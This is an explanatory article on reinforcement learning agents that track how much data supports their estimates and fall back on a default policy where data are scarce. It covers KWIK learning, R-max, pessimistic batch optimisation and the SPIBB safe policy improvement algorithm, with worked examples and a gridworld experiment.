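# Knowing what it knows: reinforcement learning agents that defer to a safe default policy where their data are thin

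## What does it mean for a learning agent to know what it knows?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns from rewards how to act. Instead of being shown the right action, it tries things, or studies records of others' attempts, and works out which actions tend to be rewarded. Those records are usually uneven. A hospital's files may hold ten thousand cases of one treatment and two of another, and a program that learns from them will produce an estimate for both, even though it has little evidence for the second. One remedy is for the agent to track how much evidence supports each estimate and, where there is too little, fall back on a default policy, the existing, trusted way of acting. In the hospital, this would be whatever the doctors do now. Such an agent needs a measure of its own ignorance. Reinforcement learning theory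 has had such measures since at least the early 2000s, though a prominent early use of them was to encourage exploration rather than caution.

### States, policies and data

A state is whatever the agent takes into account about its situation at one moment, such as a patient's vital signs or a robot's sensor readings. An action is one of the things it can do in that state. After each action, the agent receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which is usually determined partly by chance. A state and an action available in it form a state-action pair, and most of what follows involves keeping track of these pairs. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Theorists call this arrangement a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

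What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is its average return.

An agent can learn online or from a fixed dataset. An online agent acts in the environment while it learns, so it can try whatever it is unsure about. An agent learning from a fixed dataset (also called offline or batch learning) must produce a policy from a finite record of past steps, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, without collecting more. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, treats the difference as one of coverage, meaning how well the data support the policy under consideration. An online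 agent creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline agent cannot improve the coverage of the data it is given. If those data miss the states that a better policy would visit, the offline agent cannot reliably find that policy without extra assumptions.

The simplest measure of coverage is the visit count N(s, a), the number of times the pair of state s and action a appears in the dataset. Counts also give the agent a picture of its environment. It takes the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, which yields the estimated model:

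P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

If a treatment appears eight times in some state and the patient recovers six times, the estimated chance of recovery is 0.75. If it appears twice and the patient recovers both times, the estimate is 1. If the treatment never appears in that state, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and the programmer has to choose a value. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) filled such gaps in their grid-world experiments with random rewards and transitions, which makes it clear that those values don't come from data.

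The estimated model does not separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, from randomness in the world, which would remain. After a million tosses of a fair coin, we know its bias almost exactly but still can't predict the next toss. An entry of 0.75 in the estimated model could come from eight visits or eight thousand. It describes the same randomness in both cases, but the epistemic uncertainty is much greater after eight visits, and only the visit count distinguishes the two cases.

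Hoeffding's inequality turns a count into a statement about epistemic uncertainty. In words: if an agent averages n independent observations, each between 0 and 1, then the probability that the average misses the true mean by ε or more shrinks exponentially as n grows. In symbols, with p the true mean and p̂ the average,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Theorists often use this formula because it doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n), so halving the margin takes four times the data. At δ = 0.05, two observations give a margin of 0.96, which is almost uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. A thousand observations give a margin of 0.043.

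### How thin data mislead a greedy learner

A greedy learner picks the action with the highest estimated success rate and ignores how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose an action has a true success rate of 0.3 and the dataset records only two trials of it. Both trials succeed with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which gives the action an estimate of 1.00. If the agent has 50 such actions, all independent, the probability that at least one gets a perfect estimate is 1 − 0.91⁵⁰, about 99%, and on average four or five will. Now suppose the agent also has the action people normally use, with 800 successes in 1,000 trials and so an estimate of 0.80. The greedy learner will almost always drop it for an action that works only 30% of the time. Another million trials of the usual action would not help, because the error comes from the actions with two trials.

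Buckman and colleagues give a more extreme version. Of 1,000 actions, one succeeds 99% of the time and appears 10,000 times in the dataset, while the other 999 succeed 1% of the time and appear once each. At least one of those 999 will almost certainly have succeeded on its only trial, which gives it a perfect record, while the good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials. The greedy learner therefore chooses a bad action and gets close to the worst performance available, even though the table of counts makes the good action easy to identify.

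Behind both examples is an asymmetry between two kinds of error, which Buckman and colleagues put into a general bound. Let f(x) be the true worth of a choice x, f̂(x) its estimated worth, and x* the choice that is truly best. The loss from taking the choice with the highest estimate is at most

min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The minimum is small if at least one decent choice has an estimate that is not much too low, but the maximum is small only if no choice has an estimate that is much too high. Underestimates are therefore mostly harmless as long as one good option is not badly underestimated, whereas a single large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. Maximising over noisy estimates tends to select overestimates, an effect some call the optimizer's curse.

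The example of a thousand actions in one state is less contrived than it may look, because in a problem with many states the agent chooses a whole policy. Twenty states with two actions each already allow more than a million policies that pick one fixed action per state. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks resemble the bad case, because good policies are rare and most policies have little data behind them, so a policy chosen for its inflated estimate will probably be a poor one. They offer this as a plausibility argument, and their bound need not be tight on every problem. They also cite experiments on Atari video games in which greedy methods did well on extremely large and varied datasets but collapsed on smaller or less exploratory ones, as the argument predicts. The problem arises even with exact tables and exact planning, so it does not come from neural networks or any other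 approximation.

### A route the learner never tries

An online learner can often correct an overestimate, because it takes the overrated action and gets a poor result. Underestimates are more persistent, because the agent never tries what it has underrated. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) open *Knows What It Knows* with a small example of this problem, which also shows what an agent gains by distinguishing what its data establish from estimates that merely fit the data.

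An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal over a network with three routes. The agent can see three binary features for each edge. An edge's cost is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. The true weights are [1, 2, 0], unknown to the agent, which observes an edge's cost only by crossing it. It aims to make as few trips as possible by any route other than the lowest-cost one.

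The middle route has the fewest edges, so the agent starts there. It crosses four edges with features [1, 1, 1], each costing 3, and one edge with features [1, 0, 0], costing 1, for a total of 13. It then guesses the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit these data perfectly. With those weights, the predicted costs are 14 for the top route, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so the agent keeps taking the middle route and collecting the same data. The top route actually costs 12, but the agent never learns this because all its experience comes from the middle route.

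The alternative is to check, for each edge, whether all weights consistent with the data give the same cost. The bottom route contains an edge with features [0, 1, 1]. The agent has never crossed one, but [0, 1, 1] is [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. An edge with features [0, 0, 0] costs nothing, so the bottom route costs 14 in total. (Li and colleagues print this cost as 15 in one place and 14 in another; the feature vectors give 14.) The top route contains edges with features [0, 0, 1], which no combination of the observed vectors produces, so their cost could be anything. The agent provisionally assumes a cost of zero, takes the top route on its second trip, and finds that the cost is zero. It can then compute the cost of every edge. With d features, an agent that reasons like this takes a suboptimal route at most d times.

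Both agents fit the data equally well after the first trip, but only one can mark [0, 0, 1] as a case its data don't cover. How to act on that mark is a separate decision. This agent took the adventurous option and assumed the unknown edge was free. An agent restricted to routes of known cost would have marked the same edge but stayed on the middle route, where every trip costs 1 more than necessary.

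### The KWIK protocol

Li and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a formal requirement called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "self-aware learning", but the requirement concerns only what the learner outputs and how often.

1. The learner and the environment share a hypothesis class H, which is a set of candidate functions from inputs to outputs, together with an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ.
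2. The environment fixes one function in H as the target and keeps it hidden.
3. The environment presents an input, which may be the worst possible one for the learner.
4. The learner responds with a prediction or with the symbol ⊥, meaning "I don't know".
5. A prediction must lie within ε of the true value. A single one that does not makes the entire run a failure.
6. After ⊥, the learner receives an observation of the true value, possibly a noisy one, and the process returns to step 3.

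The probability of a failed run must not exceed δ. The number of ⊥ responses over the whole run must stay below a bound B(ε, δ), which ideally grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. A learner could trivially meet the first condition alone by always responding ⊥, or the second alone by always guessing.

KWIK combines elements of two older standards. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner receives a batch of examples with correct answers, drawn from a fixed probability distribution. It must then, with probability at least 1 − δ, be accurate on new inputs from the same distribution. In mistake-bound learning, an adversary picks the inputs, and the learner must predict every time and make few mistakes in total. A KWIK learner also faces inputs chosen by an adversary, but it may not make mistakes. Instead, it may ask for the answer, by responding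 ⊥, on a limited number of inputs. Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have responded ⊥, but there is no general conversion in the other direction. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes the conversion from KWIK to mistake-bound learning in a survey of the field.

Reinforcement learning needs something like this guarantee for arbitrary inputs because an agent's policy determines which states it reaches. When the agent changes its policy to act on what it has learned, it also changes the distribution of its future inputs, so a PAC guarantee for the old distribution no longer applies. A KWIK guarantee still applies because it does not depend on a particular distribution.

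### What a learner can know cheaply, and what it cannot

The simplest noisy KWIK problem is a biased coin. There is one input, the coin, and the learner must state the probability of heads to within ε. It responds ⊥ for a while, sees one toss each time, and then switches for good to the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tosses it needs:

B(ε, δ) = (1 / 2ε²) · ln(2/δ)

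For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 50 × ln 40, or about 185 "don't know" responses. Doubling the accuracy, by halving ε to 0.05, raises the number to 738. Increasing the confidence instead, by cutting δ tenfold to 0.005, raises it only to 300.

A learner can treat an MDP with finitely many states as a collection of coins, with one unknown probability for each combination of state, action and next state, and run a copy of the coin algorithm for each. With n states and m actions there are n²m probabilities, and each copy gets a small share of the total failure probability. Li and colleagues derive a bound that grows as (n²m / ε²) · ln(nm/δ). A toy problem with ten states and four actions has 400 coins, and dividing δ = 0.05 equally among them raises the requirement per coin from 185 observations to about 485. Li and colleagues note that most of the efficient reinforcement learning algorithms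 then in the literature took this approach without using the framework's name.

A learner with noise-free observations and a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, can use the enumeration algorithm. The algorithm keeps every hypothesis that is consistent with the observations so far. When an input arrives, it computes what each remaining hypothesis predicts. If they all agree, it outputs that prediction, which must be right because the correct hypothesis is among them. If they disagree, it outputs ⊥ ("I don't know"), sees the true answer, and removes every hypothesis that was wrong. Each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis and never the correct one, so there can be at most |H| − 1 of them.

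Li and colleagues illustrate the gain with an example set in a bar with n regular patrons. One patron starts a fight whenever present, unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. The learner must predict from the list of patrons who are in tonight whether there will be a fight. Memorising the outcome for every possible guest list could take 2ⁿ "don't know" responses. Enumeration considers only the n(n − 1) possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, and it gives fewer "don't know" responses than there are pairs. With ten patrons, memorising could take 1,024 such responses, while enumeration takes fewer than 90. Enumeration also lets the learner predict correctly for many guest lists long before it has identified either patron, because the pairs it has not yet ruled out need to agree only about tonight's outcome.

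Other classes are much harder for a KWIK learner than for a mistake-bound learner. One example is conjunctions, which are rules of the form "true if and only if x₁ and x₄ and x₇ are all true". A mistake-bound learner can predict "false" whenever it is uncertain, and it makes at most n + 1 mistakes on conjunctions of n variables. A KWIK learner may need a number of "don't know" responses that grows as 2 to the power n/2. For example, the variables could be arranged in n/2 pairs, with the hidden rule requiring exactly one variable from each pair, which gives 2 to the power n/2 possible rules. If exactly one variable of each pair is true in every input, each input satisfies exactly one of these rules. The answer is then nearly always "false", and each "false" eliminates only one candidate. A KWIK learner is not allowed to guess "false" while that guess could be wrong, so with 60 variables it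 may have to respond "don't know" about a billion times.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, make the same point with a simpler class, rules that are true for exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. A mistake-bound learner errs once on this class, while a KWIK learner may abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. They propose permitting a few mistakes. With k mistakes allowed, a version of enumeration that predicts with the majority whenever the dissenting minority is small enough abstains at most (k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1)) times, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses, permitting one mistake lowers the maximum number of abstentions from 999,999 to 2,000, and a refinement lowers it to about 1,400.

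Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a mistake does. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which an error carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. Few real decisions are quite that extreme. A fatal dose comes close, but a bad film recommendation does so little harm that asking the questions needed for a KWIK guarantee would be wasteful.

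Two further limits make KWIK hard to apply directly. First, the accuracy requirement assumes that the target function is in H. If it is not, all the surviving hypotheses can agree and be wrong, and the learner will confidently output a false answer. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem, and *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) took it up. Second, suitable classes are scarce. Li and colleagues show that a learner can handle noisy linear functions of d variables with a bound that grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, and that KWIK learners can be combined into larger ones. But Arbital's *Reliable prediction*, a page on prediction where a single error could be catastrophic, remarks that KWIK-learnability is hard to establish for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. Neural networks are much more complicated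 than either, and methods for large problems usually borrow the idea of KWIK without its guarantee.

### Exploring the unknown or deferring because of it

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced the algorithm that best illustrates the original purpose of a KWIK signal, and Li and colleagues name it as one of their models. The agent labels every state-action pair known or unknown, and all start as unknown. (The original version also covers games against an opponent, where the labels attach to joint moves.) In the agent's model, every unknown pair gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary state where that reward continues for ever. The agent computes the best plan under this optimistic model and follows it. When it has tried a pair often enough, it relabels the pair as known, replaces the assumed outcome with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

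The agent never has to decide whether to explore. If its plan passes through unknown pairs, following it collects the missing data. If the plan uses only known pairs, its estimated value is at least as high as that of any plan through unknown pairs, even under the most optimistic assumption about them, so it is close to optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that in every stretch of behaviour the agent either earns near-optimal reward or has a fair chance of learning something new. Because there is a limited number of pairs to learn about, the total time spent exploring is polynomial in the size of the problem. That time can still be enormous. With ten states, a planning period of ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and an error bound of 0.1, the count threshold in their proof is about 64 billion visits per pair.

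The guarantee also has a condition that matters more for safety than its constants do. If an action leads irreversibly to a region of very low reward, an agent without prior knowledge can discover this only by trying it. Brafman and Tennenholtz accept this, define their target so that the algorithm does not have to avoid such traps, and say that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. That is true of a board game that resets between rounds, but not of a hospital ward.

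The same label supports the reverse policy. Where R-max assumes the best about an unknown pair, an agent can assume the worst, or decline to form an opinion and leave the decision to the default policy. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put optimism, greed and pessimism into one formula for the single-state case. The agent picks the action i with the highest value of

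μ̂ᵢ + α / √nᵢ

where μ̂ᵢ is the average observed reward and nᵢ the visit count. With α = 0 this is the greedy rule. A positive α adds a bonus for ignorance and a negative α deducts a penalty for it.

In the earlier example, 50 actions have two trials each and the familiar one has 800 successes in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% margins of 0.96 and 0.043, respectively. The optimist scores the familiar action at about 0.84. Even an action that failed both times scores 0.96, so the optimist would try all 50 before going back to the familiar one. That is sensible if it can learn from the attempts and bad if it must commit to one choice permanently. The pessimist scores the familiar action at about 0.76 and those that succeeded both times at 0.04, so it stays with the familiar action.

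Xiao and colleagues show that, for fixed datasets, suitably scaled optimistic, greedy and pessimistic rules are all optimal up to a logarithmic factor when judged by the worst case over all problems with given visit counts. On a particular problem, which rule does better depends on which actions the data cover. If the data cover at least one good action thoroughly, the pessimistic rule finds it, whatever the rest of the dataset looks like. If the data cover all the bad actions and none of the good ones, the optimistic rule does better, because the pessimistic rule chooses an action that the data have already shown to be bad. Xiao and colleagues also compare the loss bounds of these two rules when a random subset of the actions has plentiful data. With five well-covered actions out of ten, pessimism has the better bound for at least 99.6% of the possible subsets.

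Real datasets cover the actions that the people or programs collecting them usually took, not a random subset. If the collector was a default policy that behaves acceptably, the data contain many examples of at least one acceptable action in the states it usually visits, which is the condition under which pessimism does well. The case for deferring therefore depends on where the data came from as much as on any theorem. If the default policy is bad, deferring to it preserves its bad behavior.

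KWIK specifies when a learner must respond "I don't know" (⊥) and how often it may, but not what the agent should do next, whether that is following a default policy or taking some other action. In the original setting this omission does little harm, because an observation follows every ⊥ and the unknowns eventually run out. With a fixed dataset, no observation follows, so an unknown state-action pair stays unknown and the agent still has to act when it encounters one. Balsubramani's survey begins with a general practitioner who refers a patient with puzzling symptoms to a specialist. The referral is useful because the specialist exists, and an agent that abstains also needs something to defer to. SPIBB, a method for fixed datasets, copies the default policy on unknown pairs and optimises everywhere else, while an agent that is still learning online may be able to ask a mentor.

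## How does an agent keep to its default policy only where data are scarce?

*Reliability in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 Microsoft Research blog post, states the rule behind SPIBB as "if you don't know what you're doing, don't do it". Applying this rule to a problem with many states takes more care, because a change supported by plenty of data can lead to a state with hardly any. Anyone who combines learned parts and default parts into one policy therefore needs to define "no worse than the default" and then give an argument that the combined policy meets that definition.

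### Safe policy improvement

Write ρ(π, M) for the performance of policy π in environment M, meaning its average return from the starting state. Let π_b be the default policy and M* the true environment, which the agent does not know. A method achieves safe policy improvement if it turns a dataset into a policy π such that

P[ ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ

The slack ζ is the loss relative to the default that the user will tolerate, and δ is the tolerated probability of a larger loss. If the default's performance is 0.40, ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, then at most one dataset in a hundred may lead to a policy that performs below 0.35. The probability is over datasets because running the default again would produce different data, and some datasets are misleading.

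*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) still uses essentially this definition, as do Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Galesloot et al. point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the slack means the new policy need not be an improvement. Returning the default policy unchanged also satisfies the definition, so a useful method has to meet the condition and then perform as well as it can.

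A training method that produces good policies on average over possible datasets may still produce a bad one from the single dataset available. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), which introduced SPIBB, describes applications where this matters because nobody can correct a bad policy quickly. A company may install the same program on many devices at once, and in crop management or clinical tests the outcome of a decision may take years to appear.

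### Why the worst case is hard to compute

A direct approach is to list every environment that the data leave plausible and demand an improvement in all of them. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, set the problem up this way. Around the estimated model they draw a margin of error for each state-action pair, based on its visit count. The plausible models are those that stay within the margin at every pair, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true environment is one of them. The task is then to find the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement:

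maximise over π: the minimum over plausible M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ]

The default policy scores zero here, so the best policy scores at least zero and is safe whenever the true environment is among the plausible models.

The default's return is subtracted from the new policy's within a single model. An older kind of test compares the new policy's worst case with the default's best case, which may come from two different models. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two states. In one, the data are precise and a better action gains 1 over the default's choice. The other is uncertain, worth either +10 or −10, and both policies pass through it. The new policy therefore earns 11 or −9 where the default earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but the older test rejects it because it compares −9 with +10.

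The best policy sometimes also has to be random. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the default under one plausible model and nothing under the other, while a second action does the opposite. Neither action guarantees a gain, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss guarantees an expected gain of one half.

Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large instances in reasonable time. Even checking one fixed policy is NP-hard. Finding the plausible model that is worst for a single policy is easier, because one can work through the pairs separately and shift as much probability as the margins allow towards bad next states. With the difference of two returns, the model has to be bad for the new policy and good for the default at the same time. Where both policies use the same pair, a bad next state lowers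 both returns. Whether that widens or narrows the gap depends on how often each policy gets there and on the model's probabilities everywhere else, so the choices can no longer be made one pair at a time. The proof shows that these choices can encode Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true.

The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the default's actions are known exactly, because the default's return is then the same in every plausible model and drops out of the minimisation. Petrik and colleagues turn this into an approximate algorithm by setting the margin to zero for every action the default takes. They argue that the estimates for these actions should be good because data usually come from running the default. In their small grid problem, averaged over 40 runs, the approximation improved on the default even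 with few samples, whereas treating the estimated model as correct could do much worse than the default.

But their default always takes the same action in a given state. Laroche and colleagues object that if the default has even a small chance of taking each action, then zero margin on the default's actions means zero margin on all actions, and the algorithm becomes greedy learning.

### Restricting the search

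SPIBB changes the objective. It looks for the policy that performs best in the estimated model M̂, which is an ordinary planning problem, and moves the plausible models into a side condition:

maximise ρ(π, M̂), subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π_b, M) − ζ for every plausible M

Checking that condition for an arbitrary policy would be as hard as before, so Laroche and colleagues start from a case that needs no check. If every state-action pair in the dataset has a high enough visit count, the estimated model is accurate everywhere and its best policy is automatically safe. Real datasets almost never meet this requirement. SPIBB therefore considers only policies that match the default at every pair without a high enough count. It never tests the side condition, because a theorem covers all of these policies.

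Laroche and colleagues describe SPIBB as a "knows-what-it-knows algorithm", one that is "asking for help from the baseline when it does not know whether it knows". ("Baseline" is their word for the default policy.) The help is a table of probabilities to copy, supplied before deployment, and nobody answers questions while the agent runs. Unlike a KWIK learner, SPIBB has no limit on how often it may defer, and with a small enough dataset it defers everywhere.

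The algorithm needs the dataset, the default policy and a count threshold N∧:

1. Count the visits N(s, a) to every state-action pair and build the estimated model.
2. Mark each pair with fewer than N∧ visits as unknown.
3. Start with the default as the current policy.
4. Compute, in the estimated model, the value of each action in each state: the average return from taking that action once and following the current policy afterwards.
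5. In each state, give every unknown action exactly the probability that the default gives it. Add up the default's probabilities for the known actions and give the whole sum to the known action with the highest value.
6. Go back to step 4 with the new policy, and stop when the policy no longer changes.

Without steps 2 and 5, this loop is policy iteration, a textbook method for planning in an MDP. The steps must be repeated because changing the policy in one state changes the value of every action that leads there. Laroche and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the best policy under the estimated model among those that copy the default on unknown pairs. They report that the restriction adds negligible computation.

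The estimated values of unknown pairs may be badly wrong, and step 4 still uses them when a known action leads to a state that has unknown actions. But it weights each estimate by the default's probability of taking that action. If the default takes an action 2% of the time, an absurdly high estimate for it gets a weight of 2% in that state's value, whereas a greedy learner would always choose that action.

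SPIBB cannot change the policy in a state with fewer than two known actions, since a single known action gets its own probability back. This makes the method useless with a default that always takes the same action in a given state, because its data contain no alternatives. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* when they wrote a sensible fixed policy for a simulated boat, and solved it by making the boat act at random 10% of the time.

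Laroche and colleagues also propose a looser variant, in which the new policy may lower the probability of an unknown action but never raise it. They call the original Π_b-SPIBB and the variant Π≤b-SPIBB. The variant differs only in step 5, where it goes through the actions in a state from the highest estimated value to the lowest. Each unknown action gets its default probability until the variant reaches a known action, which gets all the remaining probability. The actions below that one get nothing. An unknown action therefore keeps its probability if its estimated value is higher than that of the best known action and loses it if its value is lower. If every action in the state is unknown, the variant reproduces the default, because it cannot lower one probability without raising another.

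### One state, worked through

The table shows an example state with four actions, A to D, and a threshold of 10. The first three rows are given, and the others show what each method does with them in one improvement step.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default policy | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Visit count | 50 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Greedy learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
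| SPIBB | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Variant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Greedy learning puts all the probability on C, which has been visited only three times. SPIBB marks C and D as unknown and leaves them at their default probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.7 to B, which has a higher value than A, the other known action. The variant starts with C, which has the highest value, and gives it its default probability of 0.2. It then gives the remaining 0.8 to B, which is known, leaving nothing for A or D.

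The estimated value in this state is 1.5 for the default, 1.7 for SPIBB, 1.8 for the variant and 3.0 for greedy learning. If C's three visits were lucky and its true value is 0, but the other estimates are right, then the default is worth 0.9, SPIBB 1.1 and greedy learning 0. SPIBB's lead over the default is 0.2 in both cases, and would be 0.2 for any values of C and D, because SPIBB and the default take those two actions equally often. The lead depends only on A and B, which have 50 and 40 visits.

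The same cancellation means that SPIBB misses most of the gain if C really is worth 3.0. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that SPIBB is not optimal by the criterion they started from, because it cannot find some safe and better policies that lie outside the restricted set.

### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy π performs no worse in the true environment than the default minus a slack of

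ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

V_max is the largest return, in absolute value, that a policy could earn, and it sets the scale. The factor 1/(1 − γ) measures how far ahead rewards matter, about 20 steps at γ = 0.95, and it appears because small errors in the model accumulate over those steps. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and they appear because the estimates for all state-action pairs have to be accurate at once. The 2^|S| appears because each pair's estimate has to be accurate for every possible set of next states. The logarithm reduces it to a term proportional to |S|. The threshold N∧ is under the square root, so halving the first term requires four times the threshold.

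The bracketed term is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. It cannot be negative, because the default is one of the permitted policies and SPIBB picks the best of them. A large predicted improvement reduces the slack, and if it exceeds the first term, the theorem guarantees a real gain.

An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues, for the policy that is best in the estimated model, has a similar form but depends on the state-action pair with the fewest data. One action that the default policy never tried is enough to make this bound useless, and Laroche and colleagues found it useless in all their experiments. The SPIBB theorem instead uses a threshold, N∧, that the user chooses. Raising it strengthens the guarantee but leaves fewer pairs on which the policy can improve. Scholl and colleagues calculate that even a test problem with 25 states needs a threshold of nearly two million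 visits for a meaningful guarantee.

The proof generalises the cancellation in the one-state example. Suppose the agent takes a known action and arrives in a state where the default's unknown actions have a total probability of 0.3. Under any permitted policy, 30% of the time the agent will do there what the default would have done. The proof treats these stretches of default behaviour, which the agent does not control, as part of the consequences of the earlier known action. The agent makes its next decision only in the remaining 70% of cases. In this rewritten problem, every decision is a choice among known actions, so the data contain at least N∧ examples of what follows each one.

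Standard inequalities then bound the error in the estimated consequences of every decision by some ε, the square root in the formula above. Errors of that size can shift the return of any permitted policy by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ) between the estimated model and the true environment. Applying this once to the SPIBB policy and once to the default doubles it and gives

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 4εV_max/(1 − γ)

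which is the theorem. A footnote to the proof adds a condition that is easy to overlook: the default policy must have collected the data. Otherwise the record doesn't show those stretches of default behaviour in their proper proportions.

The variant breaks the argument because it can delete an unknown action. The stretches between decisions then no longer match the default's, and the unknown contributions no longer cancel. In the example, the variant drops D because a single visit suggested a value of 0.5. If D is really worth 5, the variant does worse than the default by 0.15, while SPIBB, which kept D at its old probability, still does better than the default by 0.2. Laroche and colleagues say that the variant has no safety guarantee. Its loop still converges, but the theorem does not cover the policy it reaches.

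### The gridworld experiment

Laroche and colleagues tested both algorithms in 2019 on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the top right. It can try to move up, down, left or right, and it goes the intended way 75% of the time, the opposite way 5% of the time, and to each side 10% of the time. The default policy is partly random and has a performance of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the best possible policy. At γ = 0.95, these values correspond to reaching the goal after roughly 18 and 10 steps.

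The experimenters ran the default policy to generate a dataset of 10 to 10,000 journeys, trained a new policy on it with each method, and evaluated that policy in the true grid. They repeated this 100,000 times. They report the mean performance and the 1%-CVaR, which is the average performance over the worst 1% of runs, here 1,000 runs. The 1%-CVaR directly shows what happens to a user with an unlucky dataset.

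The comparison included greedy learning in the estimated model and three other methods. HCPI (high-confidence policy improvement) mixes a learned policy with the default in various proportions and uses held-back data to select a mixture. Robust MDP maximises the worst-case return over the plausible models, and RaMDP (reward-adjusted MDP) deducts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. The paper shows the results as curves, which come to this:

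| Method | Mean performance | 1%-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy learning | Above the default but far from the optimum, with no steady rise as data grow | Very poor, at times even on very large datasets |
| HCPI | Cautious on small datasets, slightly above greedy learning on large ones | Close to safe |
| Robust MDP | Below greedy learning | Too low to appear on the chart |
| RaMDP | Joint best | Below the default on small datasets |
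| SPIBB | Close behind the best | Slightly behind the variant |
| Variant | Joint best | Above the default throughout |

Robust MDP did badly because its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data were densest and the worst case therefore mildest, and did not head for the goal. It was pessimistic about everything unfamiliar instead of deferring to a default policy that already reaches the goal. RaMDP did well only with its penalty set to 0.003. At 0.004 it too avoided the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like greedy learning. SPIBB was much less sensitive to its setting. Its worst runs stayed at or above the default's level for nearly all thresholds and dataset sizes, falling slightly short only with low thresholds and ten journeys.

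The theorem does not guarantee the safety seen in this experiment. With a threshold of 20, one of the settings tested, and δ = 0.05, the first term of the slack is about 128 in a problem where no policy can earn more than 1. The competing methods had no useful guarantee either. HCPI ran with a nominal confidence of 10%. Robust MDP and RaMDP normally include a safety test that returns the default if the new policy fails, but every new policy failed, so the experimenters switched the test off. The experiment does support the mechanism of copying the default at low counts, which worked at thresholds thousands of times smaller than the proof requires.

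Greedy learning can fail even with 10,000 recorded journeys through 25 squares, because the default takes some actions very rarely and the dataset may contain only one or two examples of them. Suppose the only recorded attempt to go left from some square slipped upwards, as one attempt in ten does. In the estimated model, "left" then always moves the agent up, whereas "up" works only 75% of the time. A greedy learner that needs to go up will choose left, and in the real grid it will usually move away from the goal. More data do not reliably help. The greedy learner in this experiment assumed the worst about square-action pairs it had never seen, so it avoided them. As the dataset grows, some of those pairs get their first visit and can then look better than they are, while others get enough visits for the learner to estimate them well. SPIBB treats a pair with no visits and a pair with two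 in the same way.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Laroche and colleagues collected new datasets with a policy that chose all four directions equally often, so no action was rare, and kept the old default for SPIBB to fall back on. Greedy learning now improved steadily with more data and was safe from 100 journeys onwards. The theorem no longer covered either SPIBB algorithm, but both still did significantly better than the other methods. They were not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 journeys.

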